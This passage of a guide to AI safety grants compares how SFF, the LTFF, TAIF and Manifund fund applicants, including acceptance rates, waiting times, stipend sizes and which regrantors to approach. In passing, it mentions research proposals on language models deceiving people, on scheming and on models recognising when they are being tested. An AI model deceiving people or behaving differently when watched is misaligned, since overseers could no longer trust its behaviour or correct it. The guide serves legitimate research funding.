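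Applicants to SFF may get some feedback. A commenter who appears to work on SFF's S-process says that SFF asks recommenders to give positive or negative comments to organisations they evaluated. However, recommenders only have to skim each eligible application, so the comments may be brief. Lightcone Commons doesn't promise feedback in its applicant FAQ. Its evaluators write their explanations mainly for funders and each other, and applicants can't read these documents even under the most open setting. A rejected applicant may have to ask an evaluator directly for feedback.

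Neither SFF's 2026 terms nor the Lightcone Commons FAQ gives a schedule for progress reports, so grantees should ask about this before they sign, especially if a fiscal sponsor has its own requirements. By default, SFF requires grantees to release the intellectual property from the work under open licences, except where publication would make a safeguard less effective. A company that plans to sell its software needs to settle this before accepting the money.

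An SFF grantee who wants more money must apply again. The recommenders change from round to round, so the one who championed the project last time may not take part in the next round.

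## Applying for a small or early grant from the Transformative AI Fund or Manifund

Many people in AI safety got their first grant from the LTFF. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* by Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair. The fund made only 20 grants in 2025.

Caleb Parikh, the last head of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), explains its closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. One reason is that several other funders now make many small grants, which few did in 2017. Parikh also doubts that full-time grantmakers can know the work they fund deeply enough, so the LTFF had relied on researchers and founders who made grants part-time. By 2026, they had other projects they thought more valuable. They chose not to pass the fund's name to a new team because its record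 reflected their own judgment, and they thought a new team should build its own reputation.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its old managers kept control of up to three quarters of that, mainly to spend through the first Lightcone Commons round, and the rest became TAIF's first money. Applicants who had agreed to sharing didn't need to reapply, because the managers sent their pending applications to Lightcone Commons. Anyone who refused has to approach TAIF separately. Lightcone Commons waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid a conflict of interest, but one reader objected that favouritism is the bigger risk, because the field is so small that many applicants will be the managers' friends or former colleagues.

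### How the LTFF judged small requests

As of 1 November 2026, TAIF had published no grants, so the LTFF's explanations are still the best public guide to how a funder judges a small AI safety request. They describe how a former team made decisions, and TAIF's staff may judge differently.

One LTFF manager compared each request with a break-even grant, one that only just deserved the money. If a break-even grant costs $20,000, a $60,000 request has to do more good than three of them. Suppose each of the three would let someone try research for a few months, with a one in five chance that the person stays in the field. Together they would add 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 researchers on average, so the $60,000 project has to be worth more than 0.6 additional researchers.

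The test favours applicants who can start small. If $20,000 is enough to show whether an idea works, the pilot only has to be better than one break-even grant. Managers mostly made these comparisons in their heads, and one guessed that they did an explicit calculation for 5–20% of grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund also published disguised versions of requests that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One applicant wanted $60,000 for six months of independent research on how language models' understanding of time might help them deceive people. The applicant had published at major machine learning venues and expanded a volunteer programme from 20 people to more than 150. Another request was for $65,000 to pay three people for three months to build a test of goal-directed behaviour in language models. A third was for $6,000 to fund weekends spent replacing parts of a language model with readable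 programs.

The fund didn't reveal which of these it accepted. The first applicant was near the borderline despite a good publication record, and so was the third, despite asking for only $6,000.

The managers gave fuller reasons for some of the grants they made. In 2023 Oliver Habryka defended a $220,000 stipend for the researcher Alexander Turner, although he disagreed with much of Turner's research direction. Turner had found more of interest in that direction than Habryka expected, and Habryka especially wanted to reward work that had shown him to be partly wrong.

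Parikh had more doubts about a $72,827 grant for a workshop in Japan run by Conjecture, an AI safety company. He had concerns about the company and wasn't sure the grant would change what it did, because an organisation with flexible money can pay for its most attractive project itself and ask funders to replace the money. He estimated that these problems cut the grant's cost-effectiveness to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but still thought the grant was worth making. An organisation with savings should therefore explain what it would drop without the grant.

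Habryka calculated stipends by taking 30% off what the person could earn in industry, though he thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more for taxes, insurance and similar costs. The Polish researcher's $25,000 for four months is $75,000 a year, which matches an industry salary of about $107,000 if the self-employment supplement is left out. If she could earn much less than that in Poland, she should show how much of the $25,000 is for computing and other costs.

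### How many applicants succeeded, and how long they waited

From January 2022 to April 2023, the LTFF evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended more than 300 grants, so roughly three in ten succeeded. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* (2026) puts the acceptance rate for 2023 at 19.3%. That number comes from a machine-written summary, but a fall is plausible because the fund had less money and raised its standard at the end of 2022. The fund estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

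Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, ran a more recent and much more competitive round that closed in July 2026. According to Manifund, the round funded 33 of 581 applications, or about 6%, with an average grant of about $30,000.

The LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives a mean of 54 days across all years, so some people waited far longer. Bergal admitted that the fund couldn't reliably answer urgent applications in time, although EA Funds had said it might answer them within a few days.

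In 2023 one applicant complained that they had heard nothing for four months, despite sending two emails. A manager apologised for missing the emails. The fund had also put about 40% of the grants above its standard on hold while it raised money, and at least one applicant didn't know this.

*Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023), in which Linch and the other managers took questions, contains more of these complaints. A critic argued that a fund that missed its own eight-week limit was failing at the basics. Linch largely agreed and pointed out that Manifund was faster. Parikh replied that he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and SFF. Another manager blamed a fivefold increase in volume, but the critic thought the fund had already had enough time to adapt.

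Approved applicants could also face delays. In 2025, EA Funds paused grant processing in June and July, so people whose grants were recommended by 1 June had to complete their checks by 10 June or wait until August for payment. It's worth having identity and bank documents ready before a decision arrives.

### What TAIF offers

TAIF is meant to avoid some of these delays by having full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and has worked in venture capital. Habryka told Chen that he doesn't believe in professional grantmaking, because people who do nothing else lose direct experience of the work. That may make their judgment worse, but an applicant who is running out of money will probably care more about having full-time staff who can answer sooner.

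EA Funds accepts TAIF applications at any time from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project. Grants are typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. TAIF mainly funds technical AI safety and governance, along with supporting work such as training and forecasting. It also considers projects on AI sentience but expects to fund few.

Biosecurity projects now need a connection to AI. One of the LTFF's borderline requests was for $105,000 to work on DNA screening standards, and TAIF would probably reject it as out of scope.

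Like Coefficient Giving, EA Funds takes a hits-based approach and expects most of TAIF's grants to achieve little or nothing. It hopes to find projects that its staff would never have thought to request, so an unusual idea may do better with TAIF than in a call for proposals with a fixed list of subjects.

TAIF started with about $1 million, enough for 16 grants of $60,000. EA Funds was trying to raise several times more, but until it succeeds, TAIF may have to turn down projects it likes, so a modest first request is safer.

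At the launch, EA Funds declined to promise a turnaround time and warned that the first few months would be slower, so the six to eight weeks that Manifund lists are only a rough guide. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report, with response times, before the end of 2026. Manifund had found no report by 1 November. It had also found no TAIF grants in the public database, but the database had no third-quarter entries for EA Funds' other funds either.

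TAIF has no outside assessment yet. The donor organisation behind Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* has not evaluated it and doesn't recommend it. Once the quarterly report appears, its response times should be a better guide for applicants than the current estimate.

TAIF and Lightcone Commons are also less independent of each other than they look. Lundin and Parikh, who advises TAIF, are both among the 15 evaluators Lightcone Commons had confirmed by 1 November. Applying to both still makes sense, because the other 13 evaluators may disagree with them.

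### Posting a project on Manifund

A Manifund applicant first posts a public proposal with a minimum (the smallest sum on which the project can start) and a full goal. The Polish researcher could set a minimum of $25,000 and a goal of $120,000. If a smaller experiment would still be useful, she should set the minimum lower, because most regrants are small. Of the 146 regrants Manifund lists from April 2025 to June 2026, half were for about $6,000 or less, and only 20 were for $25,000 or more.

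She should then write to regrantors who have funded projects like hers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is an obvious choice. He wanted to spend his budget mainly on individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. In August 2025 he gave $3,000 to a project comparing ways to measure whether models recognise that they are being tested, which is close to her subject.

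One regrantor's support can attract other regrantors. Timaeus got its first $143,000 this way in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, funded its proposal, and two other regrantors added money because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*. In March 2026 four regrantors gave $10,000 each to Transluce, a research organisation. The researcher could also raise $25,000 from several regrantors, even if none of them wants to pay for the whole pilot.

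Manifund's staff also have to approve the project. Manifund then acts as fiscal sponsor, gets the grant agreement signed and transfers the money, so the applicant doesn't need to find a sponsor. Companies can receive grants too, but Manifund prefers investments or loans for larger sums. The grantee later posts updates on the project's page.

Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, got one of the largest recent regrants. In April 2026 Joel Becker gave it $150,000 in two payments as bridge funding, which keeps a group going until it can raise more. Becker already thought highly of the group's leader, and he wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the team. An equally good group that neither he nor his colleagues knew would have had a harder time getting the grant.

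### Which regrantors may have money

In August 2026 Manifund was still raising money for its next group of regrantors. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) proposed giving 10–15 people $100,000 each if Manifund raised $2 million. With $5 million, Manifund would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others.

In September, Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* listed 34 people and proposed a different plan for $2 million, with $50,000 for each person. Many had agreed, but Manifund didn't yet know whether others were interested. Funding the Polish researcher's pilot would take half of a regrantor's $50,000.

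The people in this table are all on the September list, and their earlier grants give some idea of their interests.

| Regrantor | Work | Grants from April 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Becker | Anthropic | 11 grants averaging about $32,000, including career support and tests of AI systems |
| Ryan Kidd | Head of MATS | 38 grants of up to $20,000, many for travel, small research projects and events |
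| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Research tools and early-career researchers, plus $200,000 for the research group Forethought |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | Speculative research, including two projects that got $40,000 each |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | Small, unusual research projects and $97,000 for a film about AI |

Hobbhahn isn't on the September list, though Manifund would welcome back nearly all its former regrantors. The researcher should ask whether Hobbhahn still has a budget before writing a proposal for him.

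Like regrantors, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives money through Manifund. Between January and 1 November 2026 it made 28 grants there worth $2.77 million, while donations across the whole site came to $7.05 million. The fund has no application form, so Manifund suggests posting a proposal on the site to get its attention.

Manifund also runs the Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch. It has $500,000, mainly makes grants of $25,000–$150,000 and aims to decide in about a week. It was still open on 1 November. Its grant sizes fit the researcher's pilot better than those of most individual regrantors.

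### Speed, publicity and being known

On Manifund, one enthusiastic funder can quickly change someone's plans. In October 2023, Becker gave Rob Long $7,200 to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

Manifund uses such stories to raise money from donors, and it chose them from hundreds of grants after seeing the results. It also estimates that its early funding for Timaeus would have grown 53-fold as an investment, because Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. But raising a lot of money doesn't prove that the research was good, and most grantees shouldn't expect a similar outcome.

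A public grant can lead to more money sooner than that. Leech's review of AI safety research in 2024 began with $8,000 from Nanda. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving then paid for the rest. But anyone can see that a proposal has attracted no money, and some applicants would rather be rejected privately.

The bigger problem for a newcomer is becoming known to regrantors. Forethought received $365,000 from five regrantors in February 2026, more than a sixth of all the money regranted between April 2025 and June 2026. Nanda, who gave the largest share, had asked Forethought to apply. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* reports that many of that year's regrantors, including Hobbhahn, had previously received Manifund grants. This probably helps them recognise good early work, but it also keeps many decisions within one network. TAIF's small staff may have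 blind spots too, but it's their job to read applications from people they don't know.

BlueDot Impact may be faster than TAIF and requires fewer contacts than Manifund. As of 1 November, its Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 took five days on average, and its Seed Grants of $20,000–$200,000 for new projects and organisations took about four weeks. BlueDot took over Coefficient Giving's career development and transition programme on 4 September 2026, so people seeking that funding now apply to BlueDot.

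### What grantees have to report

EA Funds' launch terms for TAIF don't set a reporting schedule. TAIF's sister fund for community projects asks grantees to fill in a short form, according to Barnes, and TAIF may do something similar. Grantees should ask about reporting before signing.

EA Funds also plans to describe some of TAIF's grants in its quarterly reports, so anyone who needs privacy should say so early. Such requests were common at the LTFF. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports.

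Manifund grantees report publicly by posting updates and a final report on the project's page. These reports take more care than a private form because future funders may read them. If the researcher's pilot finds no difference in how models behave under test, she should say so plainly and explain what she would try next, since a regrantor deciding whether to pay for the full year will want to know both.
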